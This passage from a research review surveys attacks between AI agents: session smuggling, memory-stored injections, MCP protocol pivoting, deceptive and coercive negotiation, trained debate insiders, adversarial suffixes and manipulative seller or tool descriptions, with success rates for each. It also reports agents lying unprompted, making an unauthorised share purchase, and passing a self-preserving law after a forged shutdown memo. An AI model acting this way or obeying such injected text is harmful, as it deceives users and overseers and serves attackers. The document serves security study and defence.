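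A better test would change only the reviewer's model. Wang instead had a different model draw up its own plan for the same goal, and flagged the attacked plan if the two plans differed too much. This method caught 71 to 89 per cent of the attacked GPT-4o plans and all of the attacked Llama plans. But under two of the attacks it also flagged every plan by DeepSeek-R1, although by Wang's measure those attacks had not changed DeepSeek-R1's plans. Two models can plan the same trip differently without any attack, and the method seems to pick up such differences as well as tampering. Using a different model as reviewer may still be sensible, but these results don't show that it is necessary.

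### Long conversations with another owner's agent

A hostile agent that stays in conversation with its target can attack more gradually. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated this in October 2025 and called it agent session smuggling. The demonstrations used Agent2Agent (A2A), an open standard that lets agents with different owners exchange tasks and remember the conversation so far.

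In one demonstration, a user asks a financial assistant for news about the AI market, and the assistant passes the request to a research assistant that the attacker controls. Before delivering the news, the research assistant asks a series of apparently harmless questions, and the financial assistant's answers gradually reveal its earlier conversation with the user, its instructions and its tools. In a second demonstration, the research assistant sends extra requirements for the task instead of questions, and the financial assistant buys ten shares that the user never asked for. In an ordinary chat window, the user would see only the news.

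The financial assistant cooperates because it started the exchange and the questions seem necessary to finish the job. Under the rule Kariyappa and Suh propose, it should not disclose anything the user hasn't authorised, but it first has to recognise that answering a clarifying question would disclose such information. The attacker can also adjust each question to the last answer, which a web page can't do. Proof of identity wouldn't help much, since the research assistant isn't impersonating anyone.

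Unit 42 gives no success rate for these demonstrations, so they show only that the attack is possible. The group had not seen the method used in a real attack. It attributes the problem to trust between agents rather than a flaw in A2A, and considers the risk lower when one organisation controls all the agents. Its parent company, Palo Alto Networks, sells products that protect against such attacks, so it has a reason to stress the danger, but the group published the steps in enough detail for others to check.

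### Attacks that remain in memory

An agent with long-term memory may save part of a hostile message and read it days later as one of its own notes. By then the agent may have no record of who sent the message or why it was suspicious.

*When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) measured the two stages separately. The researchers sent malicious text in emails and calendar invitations to agents with no active defences, and later gave the agents a harmless request related to the text. On average, the agents saved the text in 98 per cent of cases, and the later request activated it about 60 per cent of the time. The text came from outside the system, but a peer's message can enter memory in the same way.

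The American company Emergence AI studied how agents with memories behave when they live together for weeks. Inc. Russia reports that the company ran eight virtual towns of ten agents each. Seven towns each used a single model, such as Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.5 Flash, and the eighth mixed several. The agents earned a digital currency, voted on laws and built tools. Most of the towns ran for 16 days.

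Between the fourth and seventh days, the researchers sent the agents malicious material in three waves. The first was a link from an unknown sender, the second was a similar message that seemed to come from another resident, and the third was a message that contained the malicious instructions, so agents didn't have to open a link. The town that ran on Grok 4.3 had already failed for lack of energy. In each of the other seven towns, agents recognised the threat and warned their neighbours. Some of them still went on interacting with the material, and a few saved it as useful technical information. One agent tried to open the malicious link again about 46 hours after the attack had ended.

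That single case doesn't show how often stored attacks return. But as Techno-Science points out in its account of the study, a check made right after the attack could have suggested that the danger was over. The warnings are also less reassuring than they sound, because an agent may tell its neighbours that a link is dangerous and then save the address in its notes without the warning. The study can't show whether the supposed neighbour was more convincing than the stranger, because the agents had already met the first wave when the neighbour's message arrived.

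On the tenth day, the researchers showed all the agents a forged memo from the town's administrator, which claimed that humans were preparing a law to shut down advanced AI systems, including the town itself. According to Inc. Russia, no town's agents checked the claim before acting on it. Within 78 minutes, the Gemini agents passed a law to preserve their legacy. Some of the DeepSeek agents investigated and published a correction after 2 hours and 45 minutes, but the false version continued to circulate. The memo gave no orders, so the agents decided for themselves how to respond, and they spread the false news to one another without further help from the attacker.

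### Attacks on deployed systems

Researchers ran all of these attacks on systems they had set up themselves, although some used published frameworks that anyone can install. The best evidence from software in use comes from Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent security researcher. His demonstrations involved the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic launched in 2024 to connect language models with tools and data.

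Mohiuddin's attack begins with a minor agent, such as one that translates text or analyses data, because these often have weak safeguards or none. The attacker gives this agent a malicious instruction, and the agent passes it on as an ordinary task. The next agent trusts messages from inside the organisation and carries out the instruction, although it might have refused the same request from an outsider. In some cases, this made a server send requests to parts of the internal network that the attacker could not reach directly. *Le Model Context Protocol (MCP), utilisé pour les communications entre agents IA*, on the French site Developpez, reports that Google, JPMorgan Chase, Weaviate, Rapid7, the French government's digital directorate and the US federal government have acknowledged vulnerabilities related to MCP.

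These flaws differed widely in severity. According to the Russian report *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP*, the flaw in Rapid7's tool scored 2.7 out of 10, and the one in Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases scored 8. Google's software had a conventional bug in which it followed redirects to internal network addresses without checking them properly. Google fixed it in a conventional way, by restricting which addresses the software may contact. This limits what a deceived agent can do with the tool, but it doesn't make the agent harder to deceive.

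Mohiuddin calls the technique protocol pivoting, because the instruction enters through one communication system and exploits the trust built into another. Markus Vervier of the security firm X41 D-Sec considers it a form of prompt injection. That is reasonable, although the second agent gives the attacker access that an injection into the first agent alone would not. The demonstrations show that the attack can work in real organisations' software, but they were proofs of concept. They don't show how often it would succeed or whether criminals have used it.

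## How can one agent change what another agent prefers or believes?

The forged memo in Emergence AI's virtual towns changed what whole groups of agents did because they believed it. *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways one agent can steer another's decision. Persuasion gives the target arguments or a new way of looking at a choice, so that it comes to prefer what the influencer wants. Deception gives the target false information to reason from. Coercion uses threats and penalties to make some options worse for the target.

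Suppose the research agent from the earlier example wants the terminal agent to install the second of two libraries. It could argue that the second library has clearer documentation, claim falsely that nobody maintains the first, or threaten to report the terminal agent as faulty if it installs the first. The terminal agent may install the second library in all three cases, but for different reasons. If it believes the lie, it still wants a maintained library, and correcting the lie should reverse its choice. If it gives in to the threat, it may still think the first library is better.

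Smith and colleagues told an influencer to use one of these routes and compared the results with runs without that instruction. In three settings where the target reviewed the influencer's proposals, all three routes led it to approve more proposals it should have rejected. Deception had the largest effect, but influencers told only to persuade often lied too. In two other settings, the agents were peers, and neither had authority over the other.

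### Arranging a meeting

In the scheduling experiment, two agents, an influencer and a target, negotiated a time for their users to meet. The target's first choice was bad for the influencer, but one slot was acceptable to both. The influencer scored 1 for its own first choice, 0.5 for an acceptable slot, and 0 for a bad slot or no meeting. Smith and colleagues paired six influencer models with three target models and ran about 2,000 negotiations under each instruction.

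Influencers instructed to negotiate fairly nearly always accepted the compromise and scored 0.51 on average. Instructions to deceive raised the score by 0.28 or 0.29, depending on the estimation method, and the influencer got its first choice in 70 per cent of runs, compared with 3 per cent when negotiating fairly. Influencers instructed to persuade got their first choice in 36 per cent of runs, but another 35 per cent ended with no meeting, so the average score stayed at 0.51. Those instructed to coerce got their first choice in 54 per cent of runs and failed in 45 per cent, for an average of 0.54.

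These averages combine very different results for different targets. In each cell of the table, the first number is the percentage of runs that ended on the influencer's first choice, and the second is the percentage that ended with no meeting.

| Instruction to the influencer | Claude Sonnet 4.6 as target | Gemma 4 31B as target | GPT-5.4 mini as target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiate fairly | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 8 / 0 |
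| Persuade | 1 / 62 | 47 / 23 | 62 / 19 |
| Deceive | 53 / 25 | 82 / 2 | 84 / 6 |
| Coerce | 13 / 83 | 79 / 20 | 73 / 26 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost never gave in to persuasion. It offered a compromise in 94 per cent of those runs, but the influencer usually held out for its first choice until time ran out. The influencer therefore did worse by trying to persuade Claude Sonnet 4.6 than by negotiating fairly in five of six pairings. With the other two targets, it did better by trying to persuade in seven of twelve pairings.

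Some of the apparent persuasion may just be stubbornness. An influencer that negotiated fairly gave up its first choice in nearly every run, while one told to persuade did so in only 19 to 38 per cent of runs, depending on the target. A target that wants a meeting may accept a bad slot from a partner that won't compromise, however weak the partner's arguments are. An influencer told to insist on its first choice without offering arguments would have been a better comparison.

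The evidence for deception is stronger. When the influencer refused to move, Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always refused too if the influencer had been told to persuade, but accepted the influencer's slot about two-thirds of the time if it had been told to deceive. Since the influencer held out in both cases, stubbornness can't explain the difference, and the lies must have had an effect that the arguments did not.

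The coercion results are harder to compare with the rest. The influencer could threaten to file a bad review or a misconduct report, but it was also told not to concede. These negotiations also stopped after 8 turns instead of 12 because of a set-up mistake. Every failed negotiation reached that limit, so some might have ended in agreement with more time. Smith and colleagues therefore treat the measured effect of coercion as a minimum.

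### Redirecting a colleague's research

The other experiment with peers involved two agents on the same research team. Both worked on training a strong AI model with the help of a weaker one, and they shared files, a leaderboard and a forum. One agent, the influencer, had the hidden objective of getting its colleague to switch to a different line of research. It could only post findings on the forum and couldn't threaten its colleague or message it directly. Its instructions also forbade it to invent findings.

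In one scenario, the target was testing giving more weight to training examples the weaker model was confident about, and the influencer promoted a method based on the strong model's internal workings. In another, the target had a promising but uncertain result to follow up. In the last, the target was free to explore, and the influencer tried to draw it towards a single approach. Another model, GPT-4.1 mini, read the target's posts and files and scored from 0 to 1 how far its work had moved in the influencer's direction. A score of at least 0.5 counted as a change of direction.

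Researchers change direction for ordinary reasons too, so Smith and colleagues compared these runs with others in which the other agent pursued its own research in good faith. The hidden objective raised the rate of changes by 21.36 percentage points. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to influence a copy of itself, the increase was more than 62 points. Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.1 Fast also had large effects on at least two of the three targets, while GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash had small or no detectable effects. The increase was statistically significant in 12 of 23 pairings, and none showed a significant decrease.

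An influencer model with a low figure may still be persuasive, because it may not have tried very hard. In the other settings, some models refused to use the intended route. The outcome depended heavily on which model was the target in scheduling and on which was the influencer in research, so testing one member of a team isn't enough to determine the team's risk.

An agent also seems more likely to influence another over a longer series of sessions. In a small pilot, Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to redirect GPT-5.4 mini while the two agents took turns working, over either 8 or 16 sessions. The target changed direction in 3 of 15 runs (20 per cent) with 8 sessions and in 64 per cent of 207 runs with 16. Fifteen runs are too few for a precise estimate, but a short test could easily miss this kind of influence.

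### An insider in a debate

Developers sometimes have agents debate a question, hoping they will correct one another's mistakes. Each agent answers alone, reads the others' answers and arguments, and then answers again. Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasion from Within*, added a malicious agent, the insider, to a group of three honest ones. The honest agents ran on Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, and discussed difficult multiple-choice questions for three rounds. A majority vote over their final answers decided the result. The insider defended a wrong answer but had no vote, so it could succeed only by getting honest agents to change their answers, whether or not they also changed their minds.

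Ju and colleagues trained one model on records of earlier debates to imitate the honest agents, then trained the insider by having it argue with that model. During a real debate, the insider drafts several messages, uses the model to predict how the honest agents would respond to each, and sends the one that seems most likely to succeed.

The honest agents answered correctly 68.9 per cent of the time without an insider and 25.4 per cent with one. An untrained model that defended the same wrong answers reduced their accuracy only to 61.0 per cent, so most of the damage came from what the insider had learned about these agents. Training alone reduced accuracy to 31.9 per cent, and choosing between drafts reduced it further to 25.4 per cent.

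The imitation was accurate because the honest agents were predictable. From the second round on, it gave the same answer as the real agent in 82.7 per cent of cases. When the real model was given the same input twice, it repeated its answer only slightly more often, in 84.7 per cent of cases. An attacker who can collect enough of a group's conversations can therefore test attacks on a close copy of the group beforehand.

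The insider was also hard to spot. Ju and colleagues used a language model to look for the malicious agent in the transcripts, and it identified the right agent in 13.0 per cent of debates. It also flagged an agent in 20.5 per cent of debates that had no insider. It caught the insider in the strongest earlier attack 58.7 per cent of the time, so the new insider's messages must have looked much more like an honest agent's mistakes.

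This insider had unusual advantages. It knew the honest agents' system prompts, learned from about 3,000 recorded debates and refined its approach in about 3,000 live ones. One of the three honest agents had also been told to be suggestible. Still, the attack worked about as well on four sets of questions that the insider had not trained on. Ju and colleagues largely undid its effect by training the honest agents to keep the answers they would have given without the insider. This raised accuracy under attack to 68.8 per cent, but they did not retrain the insider to get round the defence.

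A second experiment shows why a group's failure is weak evidence of persuasion. Three honest agents had to converge on one number between 0 and 20 within ten rounds. They succeeded in 45.8 per cent of games without an attack and in 14.0 per cent with a trained insider. But an insider that only announced random numbers lowered the rate to 30.4 per cent, about half the drop, without making any real argument. The target model mattered here too. The trained insider was the most effective attacker against four of six other models and had no effect on Gemma 3 12B.

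### One manipulated agent in a larger group

An attacker who cannot join a group may still manipulate one of its members. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Can an Individual Manipulate the Collective Decisions of Multi-Agents?*, studied an attacker who knows which model one agent uses but nothing about the other agents. Their attack, M-Spoiler, adds a string of characters to the text under discussion. A program searches for a string that pushes the known model towards a chosen answer, testing candidates in a simulated debate against a copy of the model that always disagrees. The debate is meant to find strings that make the manipulated agent keep its position when its peers object.

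In the main task, the agents judged whether a request was harmful or safe, and the attacker wanted them to call harmful requests safe. The table shows how often the attack succeeded when one Qwen2 agent discussed the request with different numbers of Llama 3 agents. Two agents had to agree on the answer, and larger groups decided by majority.

| Agents in the group | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|
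| 2 | 96.5 |
| 3 | 64.6 |
| 4 | 54.9 |
| 6 | 35.4 |
| 11 | 22.2 |
| 21 | 13.9 |
| 51 | 11.3 |
| 101 | 9.4 |

A larger group is safer against a single manipulated agent, but the last row is still surprising. For the attack to succeed, at least 51 of the 101 agents had to call a harmful request safe, even though each agent read a reply from only one randomly chosen peer per round. The wrong answer may have spread from agent to agent, or the added string may have affected some of the Llama 3 agents directly, since it was part of the text they were discussing.

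Adding agents helped protect the group only when it reduced the share of agents that were manipulated. Liu and colleagues also compared groups of 3 and 15 agents, a third of which used the model the attacker knew. The attack succeeded in 57.5 per cent of cases in the small group and 72.5 per cent in the large one. A company running many copies of one model would be in a similar position, because a string that works on one copy should work on the others.

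The partner's model mattered as much as the number of agents. In pairs, the string written for Qwen2 succeeded 96.5 per cent of the time when the partner was Llama 3, but 57.6 per cent with Llama 2, 20.1 per cent with Mistral and 7.6 per cent with Vicuna. These are small models from 2023 and 2024 that were limited to 15 words of explanation, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current agents.

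Liu and colleagues also asked ten people to judge 48 of the misleading answers. Almost none of them agreed with the answers that called harmful requests safe. In a different task, where the agents judged whether two questions meant the same thing, people agreed with the misleading answers nearly 30 per cent of the time. Messages that people find unconvincing can therefore still persuade agents, and a person who checks a transcript for dangerous arguments may dismiss the ones that worked. The study is small, and people may recognise harmful requests much more easily than these models did.

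### Influence through other agents

In a large network, an agent may never hear from the original persuader. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) describes 4,400 simulations of ten rounds each, using GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two Gemini 2.5 models. Each simulation had 18 to 42 agents, connected in the same pattern as groups of real Twitter accounts. One agent argued for a policy statement, and in half of the runs another argued against it. The rest read a short feed and could post, comment, repost, like or do nothing.

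After each round, they asked every ordinary agent how far it agreed with the statement, with seven possible answers. They didn't simply record the answer the agent chose. They took the probability *p*ₖ that the model assigned to each answer *k* and calculated a stance between 0 and 1:

*b* = Σ *p*ₖ(*k* − 1)/6

An agent that is equally likely to choose the fourth or fifth answer has a stance of about 0.58. This method can detect shifts too small to change the agent's most likely answer.

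With a single persuader, between 69 and 83 per cent of agents in the sparser networks moved at least 0.1 towards its position, compared with 22 to 52 per cent in the densest network. When two persuaders opposed each other, many individual agents swung back and forth, but the average stance usually ended close to the one the model held without any persona or feed.

The researchers counted how many posts reached each agent directly from a persuader and how many came through an ordinary agent that had repeated or reframed them. With two persuaders, each direct post was associated with a tiny shift towards that persuader's side. Over ten rounds, these shifts added up to between 0.16 and 0.32. Relayed posts from the persuader who opposed the statement were associated with a further shift of 0.015 to 0.053, and in Gemini 2.5 Pro each relayed post had about as much effect as a direct one. Agents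 that had not been told to persuade anyone were apparently passing the influence on.

These are associations, and they are hard to interpret because an agent's place in the network determined both its initial stance and which posts it saw. The results for a single persuader are also puzzling. Most agents moved towards it, but those that saw more of its posts did not consistently move further. If each post shifted the reader's stance slightly, the number of posts should have mattered there too.

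The agents rarely said that their stance had changed. Only 0.18 per cent of their messages openly reversed a position, and 12.4 per cent softened one. This may be partly because an agent has little reason to announce a small shift in a public post. Someone who monitored only the messages would have missed much of the change, as well as the influence that passed through likes and reposts.

### Answers that change before the reasoning begins

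An agent has often already changed its mind before it writes out its reasoning. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) studied debates between three copies of the same small model, with no attacker. The debates covered 2,400 questions on knowledge, moral values and safety. For comparison, the same agents reconsidered the same questions for the same number of rounds without seeing one another's answers.

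Batra and colleagues looked at cases in which an agent had changed its answer during a debate. They returned to the point just after the agent had read its peers' messages and made it answer before writing any reasoning. For Qwen3.5-9B, 65.4 per cent of these immediate answers matched the new answer the agent had given after reasoning, compared with 22.3 per cent when the agent had reconsidered alone. The difference was similar for Gemma 4 E4B (48.5 against 12.6 per cent) and smaller for Llama 3.1 8B (52.4 against 35.4 per cent). In many debates, then, the peers' messages seem to have changed the agent's answer before it began reasoning, and its reasoning then justified the change.

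A peer's reasoning can influence an agent even without the peer's answer. Batra and colleagues measured influence as the change in log p(*Y*) − log p(*X*), where *X* is the agent's old answer and *Y* is the peer's. An increase of 1 multiplies the odds of the peer's answer over the old one by about 2.7. In Qwen3.5-9B, the peer's answer alone raised this measure by 0.59, and the peer's reasoning alone raised it by 1.31.

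Labels changed the effect of identical text. When the researchers presented a peer's message as the agent's own earlier opinion, the measure moved towards that message by 0.75 to 1.30, depending on the model. Moving the message elsewhere in the prompt had almost no effect. Describing the peer as having a strong rather than a poor record on similar questions increased the shift by 0.56 to 1.91. Describing the peer as a professor rather than an ordinary member of the public increased it by 0.01 to 0.79. Soffer and colleagues similarly found that models conform more to peers described as having passed a safety audit.

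Batra and colleagues also tried to locate the peer's influence inside the models. Most language models use a mechanism called attention to draw on earlier parts of the text. Blocking attention to the peer's message removed all of its effect in Llama and Gemma but only 80 per cent in Qwen, which also carries information forward by another mechanism. A monitoring tool that tracked only attention would therefore miss some of the peer's influence in Qwen.

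In two models, ordinary debate among the agents raised the groups' accuracy by only about one percentage point over a vote on their first answers. In the third, the gain was smaller and uncertain. Debate also led all three agents to agree on a wrong answer more often than when each reconsidered alone, by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points.

The agents' votes had become less independent. Three agents are equivalent to 3/(1 + 2ρ) independent voters, where ρ is the correlation between the agents' successes and failures. After twelve rounds of debate, they were equivalent to between 1.02 and 1.07 independent voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 after reconsidering alone. If an insider persuades two agents in such a group, the third will probably agree without further effort, since most groups that began divided two to one and ended unanimous had adopted the majority's answer.

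### Is a changed answer a changed preference?

A person who has really changed their mind will usually still hold the new view next week, act on it, and apply it to related questions. The studies above provide some evidence about whether a new view lasts and affects actions, but much less about whether it extends to related questions.

In all of these experiments, the target still had its peers' messages or posts available when the researchers measured the result. A message's effect can't outlast every record of it, but it might outlast the message itself if the agent's own notes and answers remain. These experiments don't test that case, which can easily arise for an agent with long-term memory.

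Some results that look like lasting change may depend on influence that was repeated every round. In Batra and colleagues' longer debates, between 94 and 99 per cent of groups that started out divided were unanimous by the twelfth round, and few agents were still changing their answers by then. But each agent reread its peers' latest answers in every round, so the pressure to agree never stopped. In the network simulations, the software turned each agent's measured stance into a description of its persona for the next round. An agent that had come to support a policy then read that it was someone who supported the policy, which may be why its new stance lasted.

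The relabelling experiment gives a better reason to expect that some changes would last. A model gave an argument more weight when it appeared to be the model's own earlier opinion. Once an agent has written down an answer it took from a peer, it may keep that answer after the peer's message is gone, because the answer now appears to be its own. The experiment measured only the next answer, so it did not test this prediction.

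The research experiment provides the best evidence that influence changes what an agent does. The scoring model judged the target on the files the target had produced as well as its forum posts, so the target had to do different work to count as having changed direction. The scheduling result also measures an action, but that action may not reflect a changed preference. An agent that accepts a slot to save the meeting may still prefer another, and the score doesn't show which slot it would choose if the other user were free all week. In the network simulations, agents that spread a persuader's position had usually moved towards it beforehand. This isn't good evidence that the measured stance guides behaviour, because the software was also telling the agents what their stance was.

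None of these measurements shows whether a change carries over to a new question. Agents in the debates answered the same question in every round, and the network simulations measured stance with one fixed question. An agent may have learned only that its group expects the answer "B". To test whether the change carries over, an experimenter could take a terminal agent that has switched to the second library, remove the research agent's messages and keep the terminal agent's notes. The agent would then choose a library for a different project in which the same considerations apply. If it chose the second library more often than an agent that had never read the messages, the change would have persisted after the messages were removed and carried over to the new project.

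An attacker doesn't always need a change that deep. An agent that is about to make a purchase only has to favour the attacker's product until it has paid.

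## Can messages steer which product or seller an agent chooses?

A purchase is easier to interpret than a negotiation or a debate because the experimenter lists the options, knows what the user wants, and sees which seller the agent chooses. The agent can also turn to another seller, whereas in a negotiation a stubborn partner can force it to accept a bad meeting time. If a seller's text changes the agent's choice while the products stay the same, the text has changed the agent's preference.

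A seller's agent joins a market with a written description of its business, which the buyer's agent reads before it contacts anyone. Most experimenters put the manipulation in this description, so their results apply to fixed text and provide little evidence about a seller that adapts its arguments to the buyer.

### A simulated market

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a market in which some agents buy for customers and others sell for Mexican restaurants or contractors. A buyer's agent searches for businesses, exchanges messages with them, receives offers and pays for one. Each customer wants one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating, and a purchase that lacks any of these is worthless to them. The buyer's score is

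utility = *V* × *F* − *P*

where *V* is the value of the order to the customer, *F* is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it doesn't, and *P* is the price. The researchers set *V* at twice the average price of the items. If an order costs $20 on average, a suitable restaurant that charges $18 gives the customer 40 − 18 = $22. A restaurant that charges $15 but has no outdoor seating leaves the customer $15 worse off.

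The team compared an honest description with five manipulated ones. One listed invented awards and certificates, and another listed invented reviews and customer numbers. A third appealed to fear of loss by warning of food poisoning at nearby restaurants. The last two were prompt injections. The basic one was a fake system instruction to choose the business, and the stronger one was a fake emergency notice that its rivals were closed or under investigation. The team measured the average number of payments to the manipulating business, out of a possible three.

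Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted best and hardly responded to any of the five manipulations. With GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the manipulating business typically received less than one payment. The exception was the stronger injection, which affected Gemini in the restaurant market. Bansal and colleagues write that the mean payment dropped to 1.6 there, which is confusing because a drop in payments to the manipulator would suggest resistance. They may mean payments to the honest businesses. On either reading, about half of the money seems to have gone to the manipulator.

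GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-4B, did much worse. Injections often redirected all their payments, and the small models also paid more to businesses with invented awards or reviews. Qwen3-14B paid manipulators very little, but only because it rarely managed to pay anyone, so its low figure is not evidence of resistance.

The order in which offers arrived mattered more than most of the lies. Buyers accepted the first offer they received in 60 to 100 per cent of cases and hardly ever accepted the third. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had resisted every manipulation, always took the first offer in some settings. Bansal and colleagues conclude that sellers would gain more from answering quickly than from improving their products. That conclusion may be too strong. If the competing businesses were identical, as they were in a companion test of search order, buyers lost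 nothing by taking the first offer, and speed only decided between equally good offers.

In a later simulation with models from 2026, *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) ran second-hand markets of 100 agents and told 20 of them to exploit other traders. The share of these sellers' agreed deals that both sides confirmed as complete, although the item was missing or in worse condition than stated, rose from 15.4 to 33.4 per cent. For GPT-5.4 it reached 55.5 per cent. The sellers' weekly earnings rose from $20 to $33, mostly from goods they never had. Buyers' agents went through with many dishonest deals, but the lies may not be why they bought, since the study didn't offer the same buyer an honest description of the same item.

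### Why every seller is tempted

The term "preference manipulation attack" predates these markets and comes from Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024), who studied search engines that use a language model to recommend products in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*. They put up web pages for fictional cameras, hid instructions to the model in some of the pages, and asked Microsoft's Bing Copilot for a recommendation.

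Bing recommended a camera whose web page contained hidden instructions 2.5 times as often as a comparable one. Without the attack it had always recommended both, so the attacker gained because Bing recommended the rival less often. When the fictional cameras were compared with real brands such as Nikon, Bing recommended them 34.0 per cent of the time without the attack and 59.4 per cent with it, slightly more than the real ones at 57.9 per cent. The researchers had told Bing to search their own website, which few shoppers would do. But hidden text on their laboratory's GitHub page also changed Bing's answers to general questions about the laboratory.

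Nestaas and colleagues then let several of four competing sellers attack at once. This created a prisoner's dilemma, in which a seller got more recommendations by attacking, no matter how many others did, but all of them ended up with fewer than if nobody had attacked.

In this example with invented numbers, two sellers offer equally good cameras, and 100 buyers ask their agents to choose one. If both sellers are honest, each sells 50. If one manipulates the agents, it sells 80 and the honest seller sells 10, while the other 10 agents become suspicious and buy nothing. If both manipulate the agents, each sells 30 and 40 agents buy nothing.

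| | Seller B is honest | Seller B manipulates |
|---|---|---|
| Seller A is honest | A sells 50, B sells 50 | A sells 10, B sells 80 |
| Seller A manipulates | A sells 80, B sells 10 | A sells 30, B sells 30 |

Manipulating raises seller A's sales from 50 to 80 cameras if B is honest, and from 10 to 30 if B manipulates. The same is true of B, so both manipulate and each sells 20 fewer cameras than if both had stayed honest. A penalty equivalent to more than 30 sales would keep both honest. With a penalty equivalent to 25 sales, a seller would still gain by manipulating against an honest rival but would lose by manipulating against a manipulative one, so one seller would manipulate and the other would not.

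The joint loss in this example comes entirely from agents that refuse to buy. If the two manipulations cancelled each other out, each seller would again sell 50. The assumption that agents refuse has some basis, because Claude 3 Opus often refused to recommend anything when it met several attacks in the real experiment. But the size of the loss depends on how a particular model reacts, and the experiment tested models from early 2024.

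### Advertising to a model that chooses tools

An agent also chooses between competing products when it picks a tool. Tools offered through the Model Context Protocol (MCP) have a name and a description written by the seller, and some charge for each use. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MPMA*, tested whether a seller could get agents to choose its tool by rewriting the description. They gave each model six tools that did the same job, one with altered text, and ten requests that called for that job. They repeated this for eight kinds of tool, including weather reports and web search.

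The simplest change was to add a sentence at the start of the tool's description calling it the best in the world. In almost every setting, the model then chose that tool all ten times. In 2024, by contrast, Nestaas and colleagues found that similar praise for a news plugin had no effect, and only extreme claims about it or its competitors worked. The results may differ because the news plugins offered different sources, such as the BBC and CNN, which gave a model other reasons to choose. The six tools in the later study were nearly interchangeable, so brief praise could decide the choice.

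People can easily spot such a boast, so Wang and colleagues also tried four styles borrowed from advertising. They had GPT-4o rewrite each description repeatedly and kept the versions that looked least suspicious. The table shows the percentage of times each model chose the altered tool, averaged over the eight kinds of tool.

| Model | Posing as expert advice | Emotional | Exaggerated | Subliminal hints |
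|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100.0 | 95.0 | 83.8 | 88.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96.3 | 63.8 | 65.0 | 90.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95.0 | 38.8 | 78.8 | 82.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.0 | 53.8 | 28.8 | 73.8 |
| GPT-4o | 22.5 | 17.5 | 13.8 | 35.0 |

Wang and colleagues compare these figures with a baseline of 16.7 per cent, the rate at which a model choosing at random among six equal tools would pick each one. They assumed this baseline without measuring it, but models often break ties the same way every time, for example by taking the first item on a list. GPT-4o chose the altered tool either never or always in 23 of its 32 combinations of tool and style, which doesn't look like random choice. Its averages may therefore reflect the tools' positions more than their descriptions. However, the figures above 90 per cent are too high and too consistent for position to explain.

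The advertising was also hard to detect. When other language models judged whether descriptions looked suspicious, they flagged at most 5 per cent of the refined advertisements, compared with 10 per cent of the original descriptions and 37.5 per cent of those that claimed to be the best.

A test by Wang and colleagues complicates the prisoner's dilemma. They offered models eight tools for telling the time, six with manipulated names or descriptions and two honest ones. DeepSeek, Claude and Gemini chose an honest tool every time, and their stated reason was a preference for the most straightforward one. GPT-4o and Qwen3 still chose manipulated tools. With three of the five models, then, an honest seller surrounded by manipulators would do better than the manipulators, and the payoff table would no longer describe a prisoner's dilemma. Claude 3 Opus behaved similarly in 2024, when it returned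 to a neutral news plugin, or chose none, once several other plugins attacked. The test covered only one kind of tool, but it suggests that manipulation helps a seller most when few others use it.

### A valid signature on a manipulated choice

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is meant to make purchases by agents safe. The user approves and signs digital documents called mandates, which record what the user wants, what is in the cart and what the agent may pay. Altering a signed mandate invalidates the signature. In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) built a working version of AP2 with four agents that ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked it for outdoor basketball shoes.

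In the attack, a dishonest merchant hid an instruction in a product description telling the shopping agent to rank that product first. The agent did so in 10 of 10 trials, compared with 0 of 10 without the instruction. In six of the 10 trials with the instruction, the product clearly conflicted with the user's wishes, such as a preferred brand. The mandates remained valid throughout, because the signatures protect a purchase only after the agent has proposed it.

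Debi and colleagues tested one model with one shopping request, so their 100 per cent figure is a rough guide to other cases. They measured how the agent ranked products, not completed sales. In this version of the protocol, a person still approves the cart and could reject the shoes. This is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because the person sees a list the agent has already ranked and may never learn that a better pair was available.

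### False claims about a rival

Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) argue in *Standing, Not Truth* that a seller can steer an agent's choice without hidden instructions, which are recognisable once somebody looks for them. In their test, an agent has to add a software package to a project and finds two candidates. The publisher of one has added a sentence to its package's description, falsely claiming that development of the other has stopped and that its own package is the successor. The sentence gives no order, and the publisher posts it openly under its own name.

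In one example, the honest package had 69 times as many weekly downloads as the dishonest one, and its latest release was 14 months newer. The agent noted that the dishonest package had the older release but installed that package anyway, because its description called it the maintained successor. Across 90 such choices, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite chose the dishonest package every time and gpt-oss-120b chose it 73.3 per cent of the time. When the researchers removed the false sentence, neither model ever chose the dishonest package, which is some of the clearest evidence that a message changed a choice.

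The team then tested 13 more models, several of them from 2026. These models chose the dishonest package in 50.7 per cent of decisions overall, but the rate varied widely between them. GPT-5.5 chose it in 0 of 24 cases, Grok 4.3 in 3 of 72, Claude Opus 5 in 10 of 24 and Mistral NeMo in 63 of 72. A small share of the choices had nothing to do with the lie. Command R7B still chose the dishonest package in 22 of 45 cases after the researchers deleted the package's whole description, because it kept mistaking the older release date for the newer one.

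A model's stated choice also doesn't always match what it does. gpt-oss-120b's choice differed in 26.4 per cent of cases when it had to call an installation tool instead of naming a package. With the tool, Claude Opus 5 tried to install the dishonest package in 43 of 72 cases and GPT-5.5 in none. An advanced model can therefore resist this attack completely, but a buyer can't assume that a new or expensive model will.

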